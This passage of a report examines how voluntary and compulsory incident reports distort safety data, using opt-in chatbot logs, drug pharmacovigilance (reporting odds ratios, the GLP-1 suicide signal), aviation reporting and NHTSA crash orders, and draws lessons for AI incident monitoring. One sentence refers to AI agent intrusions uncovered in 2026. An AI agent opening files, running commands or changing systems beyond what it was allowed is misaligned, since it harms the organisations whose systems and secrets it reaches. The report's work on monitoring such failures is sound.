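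There is less evidence on chatbot users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared people who made a follow-up donation with people who didn't, and found that both groups used ChatGPT about equally often, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But both groups came from an already selected set of established users, so the comparison can't show how donors differ from the public.

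Donors and non-donors differed more among users of companion chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that the 237 people who donated their Character.AI logs were more likely than non-donors to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The study contradicts itself on whether donors used the chatbot more or less intensely. If unhappy users are more willing to share, donated logs could exaggerate how often conversations with companion chatbots involve people in distress.

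Researchers also screen out light users. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which gathered ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, dropped the 10% with the fewest messages. Both rules suit studies of long-term use, but they introduce survivorship bias. Someone who quit ChatGPT after getting bad advice in the first week wouldn't qualify. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) makes a related point about people who never start, whose needs can't appear in any log. Reweighting donors to match the population of users wouldn't make up for the absence of either group.

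### Missing organisations

An employee may be willing to share a conversation and know how to export it, but not be allowed to because it contains a patient's history, a client's contract or the employer's code. The organisation would have to give permission, and often its customers would too. Opt-in logs are therefore unlikely to include conversations from hospitals, banks and law firms, where AI failures could be among the most harmful.

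WildChat does include some business use. Nearly 25,000 conversations start with the same instruction to judge, as a recruiter, whether a text is a job description, and about 18,000 share an opening instruction to label terms relevant to finance. These look like automated jobs that somebody ran on the free service to avoid paying, so we can learn little from them about companies that pay for confidentiality.

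AI providers can see much more than opt-in logs contain. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, all affiliated with OpenAI, studied records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's service for organisations, in *How Organizations Use AI* (2026). One of their samples covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) examines how people use Microsoft's workplace chatbot, M365 Copilot Chat. But the provider decides what to publish from such data, and the four main findings of Chatterji and colleagues are about adoption and use, not failures.

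Provider reports can also have gaps. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, although 10% of the English conversations in WildChat's first release were sexually explicit. The companies may have included erotic content in a broader category, such as writing. WildChat probably attracts more such content than ChatGPT does, so its share on the companies' services is unknown.

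The largest gap is probably records of what AI agents did. WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat consist of chatbot transcripts, but investigating an agent's failure usually requires a record of the files it opened, the commands it ran and the systems it changed. The developer or the customer holds those records, which can contain passwords, private data and business secrets. Reading shared chats could not have uncovered any of the agent intrusions that came to light in 2026.

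## What has drug safety learned from voluntary reports?

Drug regulators have collected voluntary reports of harm since the 1960s, long enough for researchers to measure how much those reports leave out. Regulators need them because clinical trials miss rare side effects. A trial usually follows a limited number of fairly similar people for a short time, and many trials exclude pregnant women, the elderly and patients who take several medicines. Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in without any systematic search for cases.

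### Who sends the reports

Researchers mostly use three databases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, or FAERS. Patients, relatives, lawyers, doctors and pharmacists can report to it voluntarily, but a manufacturer that hears of a side effect must by law report it, as *Population scale data reveals the antidepressant effects of ketamine and other therapeutics* explains. EudraVigilance is the European Medicines Agency's equivalent. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, combines reports from about 140 countries and held 36 million of them in August 2023.

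Several people may report the same reaction. *A disproportionality analysis of FDA adverse event reporting system (FAERS) events* retrieved 16.2 million FAERS reports from a ten-year period and removed 2.2 million as duplicates.

None of these databases records how many people took a drug without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports alone. Researchers sometimes forget this. Kei and Uesawa (2025) acknowledge in *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* that FAERS can't give the incidence of a side effect, but they also write that aspirin had the highest incidence of stomach and bowel injury among the painkillers they compared. Their data show only how prominent these injuries were in reports about aspirin.

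### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) gives the standard estimate of how many reactions go unreported. It covers 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a spontaneous reporting system. Across the studies, a median of 94% had not.

The studies varied too much to correct for underreporting by multiplying every count by about 17. In the middle half of the estimates, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, so the probability that a reaction was reported ranged from 18% down to 2%. Twenty reports could therefore represent about 110 reactions or 1,000, and a quarter of the estimates imply even more.

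Serious reactions were more likely to reach the authorities in some settings. In five studies of general practice, a median of 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of serious ones, so doctors reported serious reactions about four times as often as reactions overall. In five hospital studies, however, 95% of serious reactions went unreported. In 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, 85% went unreported.

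Reporting of severe skin reactions is just as uneven. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. A centre that studies its own drug reactions probably reports more of them than most centres do.

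Many reactions go unreported because nobody recognises them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives* surveyed 132 health professionals, and 38% admitted that they hadn't always reported suspected reactions. Fifty-five had never reported a reaction, but 43 of those said they would have if they had noticed one. In the reporting funnel, unrecognised reactions are lost at detection or attribution, before anyone decides whether to disclose them. The survey has a selection problem of its own, since people who answer questions about reporting are probably more conscientious about it than their colleagues.

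Doctors and consumers also report different things. Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, examined 20,854 German reports. Serious reactions made up 79% of doctors' reports and 53% of consumers' reports. If more consumers start reporting, the average report will become milder even if the drugs and their effects stay the same.

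### Why the counts rise and fall

In 2018 the number of German reports of adverse drug reactions in children almost doubled, and reports of non-serious reactions rose 3.7-fold. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, which found a similar jump for attention-deficit drugs, attributes the increase to European rules on which non-serious reports companies had to forward. An analyst unaware of the rules might have concluded that children's medicines had become more dangerous.

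Report counts can also depend on how long a drug has been on sale. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described how reports on anti-inflammatory painkillers in Britain peaked around the end of the second year and then declined. He noted that the decline was in reports of mild reactions, while doctors went on reporting serious ones at a fairly constant level. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were also supposed to watch new drugs with special care for two years. Textbooks and papers still often cite this rise and fall in reports, known as the Weber effect, as a general law.

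The effect doesn't always appear. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) followed 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about nine months and then levelled off. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test, only six showed a statistically significant decline after the second year. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the effect for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

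These results are for total reports rather than reports per patient. If a drug's sales double while its reports stay level, people may have become half as likely to report each reaction. Hoffman and colleagues had no sales data, but they cite another study that adjusted for use and found no Weber effect either.

Publicity can also increase the number of reports, which researchers call the notoriety effect or stimulated reporting. Patients and doctors who read that a drug causes heart attacks are more likely to connect a patient's heart attack with it. Reports about similar drugs can then rise too, because a doctor who has read about one drug may start asking patients about its competitors. An analyst could mistake these reports for evidence that the whole class of drugs is dangerous.

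There is little evidence that official warnings increase the total number of reports about a drug. *Stimulated reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared real FDA alerts for 100 drugs with sham alerts on arbitrary dates. Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones.

But the total number of reports can stay flat while reports of one reaction soar. In a supplement, Hoffman and colleagues list drugs for which reports of the reaction named in the alert appeared to rise sharply. Most of these reactions involved the heart or blood vessels, and others involved suicidal behaviour and hostility. This kind of increase causes the most distortion in the statistic that drug safety researchers use most often.

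### The reporting odds ratio

Since they don't know how many patients took a drug, analysts compare its reports with the reports about other drugs. They sort every report in the database into a table with four cells, as Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) do in *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib*:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | *a* | *b* |
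| All other drugs | *c* | *d* |

For the drug of interest, the odds that a report concerns the event are *a*/*b*. For all other drugs they are *c*/*d*. The reporting odds ratio divides one by the other:

*reporting odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc*

A ratio of 1 means the event makes up the same share of the drug's reports as of reports on other drugs. Analysts commonly declare a signal, meaning a possible link that deserves investigation, if there are at least three reports and the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 1. To get the limits of the interval, they divide and multiply the ratio by exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)).

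The ratio can be right even when most reactions go unreported. Suppose the reporting probability is a factor for the drug, *p*, times a factor for the event, *q*. If *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are the numbers of reactions that actually occurred, the expected reports are:

*a = A × p₁q₁*, *b = B × p₁q₂*, *c = C × p₂q₁*, *d = D × p₂q₂*

Both *ad* and *bc* then contain *p₁p₂q₁q₂*, which cancels, so the ratio equals *AD*/*BC*, its value if people reported everything. The number of patients also cancels, because doubling a drug's users doubles both *a* and *b*.

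The numbers in this example are invented. Doctors report twice as often on a new drug as on other drugs, and five times as often on suicidal thoughts as on other reactions.

| | Reactions that occurred | Reporting probability | Reports | Reports after publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, suicidal thoughts | 25 | 20% | 5 | 15 |
| New drug, other reactions | 2,375 | 4% | 95 | 95 |
| Other drugs, suicidal thoughts | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
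| Other drugs, other reactions | 95,000 | 2% | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| **Odds ratio** | **1** | | **1** | **3** |

Before the publicity, about 98% of reactions go unreported, but the ratio is still correct. Then newspapers link the new drug to suicidal thoughts, and the reporting probability for that one combination triples to 60%. The ratio also triples, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.4, so the more complete reporting produces a false signal even though the drug is no more dangerous than before.

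Publicity about another drug can have the opposite effect. Suppose the 15 reports reflect a real danger, and the true ratio is 3. Publicity about an older drug then adds 400 reports of suicidal thoughts and 600 of other reactions to the comparison group. The odds for other drugs rise from 100/1,900 to 500/2,500, and the new drug's ratio falls to about 0.8. Researchers call this masking. An analyst who suspects masking can recalculate without the older drug, but has to know which drug's reports to remove.

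### Why the ratio can't rank drugs

Even with perfect reporting, the ratio compares a drug's harmful event with its other side effects, so a drug that also causes a lot of nausea will look safer. If *b* doubles because more patients have nausea, the ratio for suicidal thoughts halves, even though the same number of patients have suicidal thoughts.

The ratios also depend on which patients take a drug. In *Reported drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for malignant neoplasm progression in FAERS*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculated ratios for reports that a cancer had grown worse. They found signals for 49 of the 50 drugs with the most such reports. Nearly all were cancer drugs, whose users have a cancer that can get worse. One exception was dexamethasone, a steroid that doctors often give to very ill cancer patients to relieve symptoms.

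When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis in Japan's national database, some drugs changed places completely.

| Drug | Ratio in FAERS | Ratio in the Japanese database |
|---|---|---|
| Nivolumab | 33.9 | 2.3 |
| Erlotinib | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Lenalidomide | 1.0 | 10.6 |

Differences in biology are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Doctors in the countries the two databases cover prescribe the drugs for different cancers, at different stages, and have different reporting habits. Liu and colleagues therefore use the ratios to decide which combinations to investigate, and warn against reading them as a ranking of risk.

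### One signal, from report to refutation

Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and liraglutide are GLP-1 receptor agonists, a class of drugs that treat type 2 diabetes and obesity. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency began a review after it received about 150 reports of thoughts of suicide or self-harm, according to *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death*. The FDA opened an investigation the same month. More than 20 million people a year were taking the two drugs, and some of them would have had suicidal thoughts even without them.

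Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024), in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, looked for the signal in VigiBase. Their published totals give this table for semaglutide:

| | Suicidal thoughts | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | 94 | 30,433 |
| All other drugs | 77,172 | 36,064,379 |

The ratio is about 1.44, and Schoretsanitis and colleagues report 1.45, with an interval of 1.18 to 1.77. Almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from the 94 reports, because the other three cells are so large. The researchers found no such signal for liraglutide and concluded that the semaglutide signal needed urgent clarification.

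Other comparisons gave very different answers.

| Source | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Schoretsanitis and colleagues, VigiBase | Suicidal thoughts, semaglutide against dapagliflozin (a diabetes drug) | 5.56 |
| Schoretsanitis and colleagues, VigiBase | Completed suicide, semaglutide against all other drugs | 0.10 |
| Chen and colleagues, FAERS | Suicide or self-injury, all GLP-1 drugs | 0.16 |
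| Scavone and colleagues, EudraVigilance | Suicide or self-injury, semaglutide against tirzepatide (a newer drug of a similar type) | 2.69 |

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Postmarket safety profile of suicide/self-injury for GLP-1 receptor agonist*, found that suicide and self-injury made up a smaller share of reports for these drugs than for all other drugs. This is probably because the drugs cause so much nausea and vomiting, which adds to the total number of reports, rather than because they protect people from suicide. Scavone, Cerasuolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, found that digestive problems made up 35% of the events reported for semaglutide. The comparison group also includes antidepressants, whose users already have a high risk of suicide.

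The ratio for completed suicide with liraglutide was 0.18 in VigiBase. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* reported a ratio of 18.1 in FAERS, based on very few cases. The comparison groups probably differed too, but a hundredfold disagreement shows that a single ratio is weak evidence.

Publicity may have contributed to the VigiBase signal. Consumers sent in 49% of the semaglutide reports on suicidal or self-injurious reactions, compared with 31% of those for liraglutide. Semaglutide was getting a great deal of attention on social media, and we can't tell from the reports how many of these people would have blamed the drug without it.

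In January 2024 the FDA (2024) said that the FAERS reports didn't show a clear link to suicidal thoughts, because they often contained little information and the thoughts could have had many other causes. Clinical trials showed no link either, but they included so few cases that the FDA couldn't rule out a small risk.

The FDA then did two larger studies, which it describes in its final announcement (FDA, 2026). One pooled 91 trials in which 60,338 patients took a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 took a placebo. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The other used Sentinel, the FDA's network of insurance claims and health records.

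Sentinel does active surveillance, which means searching for cases in a defined population instead of waiting for reports. The FDA identified 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another kind of diabetes drug. It then searched their records for intentional self-harm, whether or not anyone had suspected the drug. It knew how many people had taken each drug and for how long, so it could calculate rates.

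Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT2 inhibitors, after adjusting for differences between the patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the two rates over time, was 0.93, with an interval of 0.81 to 1.08. At the top of that interval, GLP-1 drugs would cause about one extra case for every 10,000 people who took them for a year.

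On January 13, 2026, two and a half years after the investigation began, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the three GLP-1 weight-loss drugs that carried it. The warning was older than the 2023 reports and came from experience with earlier weight-loss medicines.

The refutation is strong but doesn't cover everything in the original reports. Most of the VigiBase reports concerned suicidal thoughts, which often don't appear in insurance claims, whereas Sentinel measured self-harm. Sentinel's main comparison was also limited to people with diabetes, although much of the concern was about people taking the drugs to lose weight. The pooled trials covered both suicidal thoughts and people taking the drugs to lose weight, but trials of these drugs often excluded people at high psychiatric risk.

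### When a signal turns out to be real

Vaccine safety monitoring in the US has the same two-part structure. Anyone can report a suspected reaction to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run. Because so many people get vaccinated, VAERS receives reports of illnesses and deaths that would have happened without the vaccine. Some campaigners ignore this and present its totals as deaths caused by vaccines.

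The CDC set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with several large healthcare organisations to answer the questions that VAERS raises. Its medical records show both who was vaccinated and who became ill, so researchers can compare vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated ones, or compare the weeks just after a vaccination with later weeks.

Voluntary reports gave an early warning about RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus that went on sale in 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in vaccinated infants. The CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Studies with comparison groups confirmed the risk, and later estimates put it at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

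The number of reports was a poor guide to whether a harm was real. Fifteen reports of intussusception after RotaShield vaccination led to the discovery of a real harm, while about 150 reports of suicidal thoughts led to a false alarm. The RotaShield reports were easier to interpret because intussusception is rare, has a clear diagnosis and tended to follow within days of vaccination, whereas suicidal thoughts are common and have many causes.

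### What carries over to AI

An analyst could calculate a reporting odds ratio for AI by replacing drugs with models and side effects with kinds of failure. The number of users cancels out of this ratio, so ChatGPT would not look dangerous just because it is popular. This would be attractive because developers rarely publish detailed figures on use.

But the ratio is only reliable if publicity isn't concentrated on particular combinations of product and harm, and the public AI incident databases are built largely from news coverage. Once reporters are interested in one company's chatbot and teenage suicide, they look for more such cases. The AI Incident Database, with roughly 1,600 incidents, is also tiny compared with VigiBase. If an analyst divided those incidents among hundreds of models and dozens of kinds of failure, most combinations would have fewer than the three reports that drug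 researchers require.

Drugs also stay the same for much longer than AI models. Semaglutide is the same molecule as when the FDA approved it in 2017, so researchers can combine years of records. A developer can change a model within weeks and keep its name. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models improved greatly on difficult conversations about suicide within three months in 2025. An investigation of its chatbot that took as long as the one into GLP-1 drugs would have described a product that no longer existed. AI incident reports therefore need the date and the exact model version, which users often can't see. A model may also be replaced before reporting stabilizes after launch, which took most of a year for most drugs in the study by Hoffman and colleagues.

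Sentinel works because insurers record prescriptions and illnesses for their own purposes, so the FDA doesn't depend on the manufacturer to learn who took a drug. For AI, the developer or its business customer usually holds the record of use, and the harm may appear only in a hospital's or bank's files. Active surveillance of AI would need access to both sets of records and a way to link them.

Copies of a model are also far more alike than patients are. A drug that harms one person may be harmless to the next, and a hundred reports usually describe reactions in a hundred different bodies. A prompt that makes one copy of a model fail will often make the others fail too, so a single report can reveal a danger to millions of users. But a hundred reports may all describe the same flaw, and the usual confidence interval would then be much too narrow because it treats them as independent.

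Because copies of a model are alike, a report about one is also easier to check than a report about a drug. Doctors can stop a drug and see whether the symptom disappears, but suicidal thoughts may pass by themselves, and restarting the drug to make sure could hurt the patient. An investigator who has the prompt and the right model version can run it a thousand times without harming anyone. Repeating the events is harder if the report is about an agent that acted on a live website or a conversation that lasted months. Repeated runs give the failure rate for that prompt only, so the investigator still needs usage records to learn how often people write similar prompts.

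## What have aviation and road-vehicle reports shown?

Aviation safety data come from voluntary reports, automatic recordings of ordinary flights, and legally required accident reports. All three cover the same industry, so comparing them can show what each one misses. Some road-vehicle reports are compulsory but still suffer from selection bias.

### Voluntary reports from pilots

The voluntary system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

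The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the job in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

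NASA can't fine anyone or take away a licence, which makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. It also keeps reports confidential: its analysts remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter. A co-pilot can therefore describe a captain's error, or a mechanic can report an employer's shortcut, with less fear of reprisal. But once those details are gone, nobody can ask the reporter further questions or match the report to the aircraft's records.

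The FAA also won't fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA within ten days and the FAA hasn't found them in violation during the previous five years. Accidents and crimes don't qualify, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with names attached.

This protection helps a pilot most when someone else has noticed the mistake, such as a controller who sees the aircraft at the wrong altitude. The reports therefore probably include too many visible rule violations and too few cases of confusion or fatigue where the pilot broke no rule. The safe-harbour protections proposed for AI developers could have a similar effect.

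NASA warns that the aviation safety reports it receives are not "a measured random sample of the full population of like events". It receives several thousand reports a year about aircraft at the wrong altitude, but doesn't know whether these are more than half of all such events or a small fraction. A region may have many reports of near collisions because its pilots know about the reporting system.

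### Events that nobody chose to report

Airlines can measure some events directly by analysing flight-recorder data from routine flights. The recorder stores hundreds of measurements, such as speed, height and bank angle, and software flags every flight that exceeded a limit, whether or not the crew noticed. The airline also knows how many flights it analysed, so it can calculate how often these events occur.

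These data can reveal habits that crews rarely report. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, has estimated that about 4% of landing approaches are unstable, meaning that the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up as it nears the runway. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon such an approach, but crews land anyway in about 97% of cases. Most of those landings end safely, so the pilots have little reason to report them to NASA.

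Recorder data also have gaps. They might show that an aircraft came in too fast but not that a controller had asked the crew to keep their speed up, which a voluntary report could explain. Software misses any danger that nobody has defined a limit for. US airlines choose whether to run these programmes, so selection can still occur between airlines, though not between one airline's flights. Anthropic did something similar for AI when it searched 481 million transcripts, but this was a single search rather than a routine one.

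Accident reports are the most complete of the three sources. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, of any accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage, and an airline would struggle to hide one. But US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Safety staff can't tell from so few crashes which of their routines are becoming more dangerous.

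### A compulsory system for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required certain companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), control steering and speed while a human watches the road.

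NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash if the vehicle's driving automation system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and the crash meets one of the order's thresholds.

| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
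| A vehicle needs towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

Companies that fail to report face penalties of up to $27,874 a day per violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

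These thresholds took effect on June 16, 2025. Before then, companies also had to report driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and there was no $1,000 threshold for automated vehicles. A fall in reports after that date could therefore be due entirely to the new rules.

The new rules also change the mix of reported crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated vehicles have 100 very minor crashes a month with other cars, and that the other car hits the automated vehicle in 80 of them. All 100 crashes would be reported under the old rules, but only the 20 in which the automated vehicle hit the other car would be reported under the new ones. An analyst might then conclude that automated vehicles had started to cause every minor crash.

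Under the amendment, companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they had no crashes. A missing report used to be a violation in itself. Now outsiders can't easily tell a company with no crashes from one that failed to report them.

NHTSA has since decided to keep the order in its current form and plans to make it a permanent regulation, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). In response to public comments, it declined to require companies to report near misses or how many miles their vehicles drive, because that would mean more work for them. It can still ask for mileage during an investigation. NHTSA describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way of comparing companies on equal terms.

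Outsiders can therefore calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage, as Waymo does. Operators must report crashes but can choose whether to publish mileage, so they still decide whether outsiders can evaluate them.

### Why a better data link produces more reports

The law can stop a company from withholding crashes it knows about, but the company can't report crashes it never hears about. The reporting deadline starts when the company has "notice" of a crash, which can come from any source, including a lawsuit, a news article or the vehicle itself. The company must report even an allegation that it hasn't verified.

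Some carmakers automatically receive data from their cars when an airbag deploys. Others rely on owners to report crashes, and an owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker with an advanced data link may report more crashes for this reason alone. Better detection can therefore make a company look more dangerous even when reporting is compulsory and every company fully complies.

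The first year's reports depended heavily on these links. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covers 392 driver-assistance crashes, of which Tesla reported 273. The most common sources were data links and customers' complaints or claims. NHTSA said in a separate announcement that the data could not be used to compare manufacturers' safety.

Data links also omit important facts. A sensor can detect that an airbag deployed but not whether anyone was hurt. Companies reported injury severity for only 98 of the 392 crashes, and 11 of those were serious or fatal. That is 11% of the crashes with known severity and 3% of all the crashes, but the true share could be higher than either if enough of the other 294 also caused serious or fatal injuries.

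The problem is smaller for driverless taxis. Their operators usually run the fleet themselves and have detailed sensor data, whereas private owners drive most cars with driver assistance.

### Tesla's late reports

A data link can also fail without anyone outside the company noticing. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many of its crash reports several months or more after the crashes. For most of these crashes, the rules required a report within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla had submitted many of the late reports in a single batch. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

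NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent to Tesla that October, lists more than 100 potentially late reports. NHTSA asked for a history of system outages and for details of faulty communication modules in the vehicles. It understood that some of Tesla's data sources had failed to identify reportable crashes and that the company was reviewing its older data. It asked whether Tesla had finished that review, and why the company hadn't reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver.

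Tesla replied in November and, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of its answer, so the public may not learn exactly what went wrong. An analyst who downloaded the crash data before the batch arrived would have counted fewer Tesla crashes for the same months than one who downloaded it afterwards.

Another investigation gives stronger evidence that reports were missing. NHTSA began it in October 2024 after four reported crashes in which FSD was on and visibility was reduced by conditions such as glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept the company from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting.

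One of the crashes killed someone in November 2023, but Tesla didn't report it until June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras' visibility is poor. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified.

The order gave an early warning here, as four reports were enough to start an investigation that now covers about 2.4 million vehicles. But nine known crashes can't show how often FSD fails in poor visibility.

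### Crashes that destroy the data link

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's public claims that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they point out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla.

The senators write that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. They cite *New Tesla FSD safety data* by Koopman (2025), a specialist in automated-vehicle safety who thinks nothing useful can be concluded from Tesla's figures. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to communication systems can affect which events it captures.

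Data lost in this way are missing not at random. Suppose cars have 980 minor crashes and 20 severe ones, and the link survives 99% of the minor crashes and half of the severe ones. The maker then receives data on about 98% of all crashes but only 10 of the 20 severe ones.

The loss probably affects Tesla's published statistics more than its reports to NHTSA. A fatal crash usually brings in the police and the press, and a news article counts as notice under the order. A severe crash without a death or much publicity could still be missing from both the statistics and the reports.

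The senators also object to how Tesla counts the crashes it does detect. Tesla includes a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, compared with 30 seconds under NHTSA's order. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over ten seconds before hitting it, the crash goes into NHTSA's data but not Tesla's. The longer window also includes some crashes that the driver caused after taking over, so neither window isolates the system's mistakes.

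According to the senators, Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with US crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones. It also compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is older and has fewer safety features. Both choices make FSD look safer.

Tesla did not respond to requests for comment on the letter, according to *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (Kirkham, 2026). NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter. On its website, Tesla acknowledges that differences between its data and the government's could make the US average too high or too low.

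### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most operators don't publish mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have, using shares such as the proportion of crashes that are rear-end collisions. Mileage cancels out of a share, just as the number of patients cancels out of the reporting odds ratio, so Jang could include every operator that files reports. But shares can't show which vehicles crash more, because they would stay the same if automated vehicles had twice as many crashes of every kind.

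Jang started with all the reports that companies had filed on automated driving systems, and removed those that weren't comparable.

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All filings | 3,773 |
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Keep cases in which the system was verifiably on | 3,253 |
| Remove parking lots | 3,031 |
| Merge reports of the same crash | 2,668 |
| Remove cases that the written account rules out, such as contact with road debris | 2,450 |
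| Keep 2021 to 2024, the years with human data | 828 |

Of the 828 crashes, 576 involved vehicles with no driver on board. The human data come from a national sample of police-reported crashes, so Jang also had to exclude automated vehicles' very minor bumps. One method kept only crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The other used a language model to judge from the company's written account whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang tried several versions of these tests and accepted only differences that appeared in all of them.

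Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times. These results mostly describe Waymo, which had 79% of the driverless crashes.

The finding on single-vehicle crashes is the more reliable of the two, because the language model tended to put too many crashes in that category, and correcting its mistakes would make the difference larger. Jang couldn't check the turning category directly because NHTSA's form doesn't record which way the vehicles were heading.

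Driverless vehicles also rarely ran into the car in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This comparison assumes that a vehicle's chance of being hit from behind depends only on how much it drives. If driverless cars brake abruptly, other drivers will hit them more often, and the ratio will understate how often driverless cars hit the car in front.

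Other apparent differences came from how companies run their fleets or fill in the form. Driverless vehicles seemed to have ten times the expected share of reversing crashes when Jang counted any tow as a sign of a severe crash. But operators often tow a vehicle that can't resume driving on its own, even if it has little damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crashes remained.

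Waymo enters "None" as the driver type for a driverless car, while General Motors' Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who searched for "None" would get 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, and might mistake one company's record for the whole industry's.

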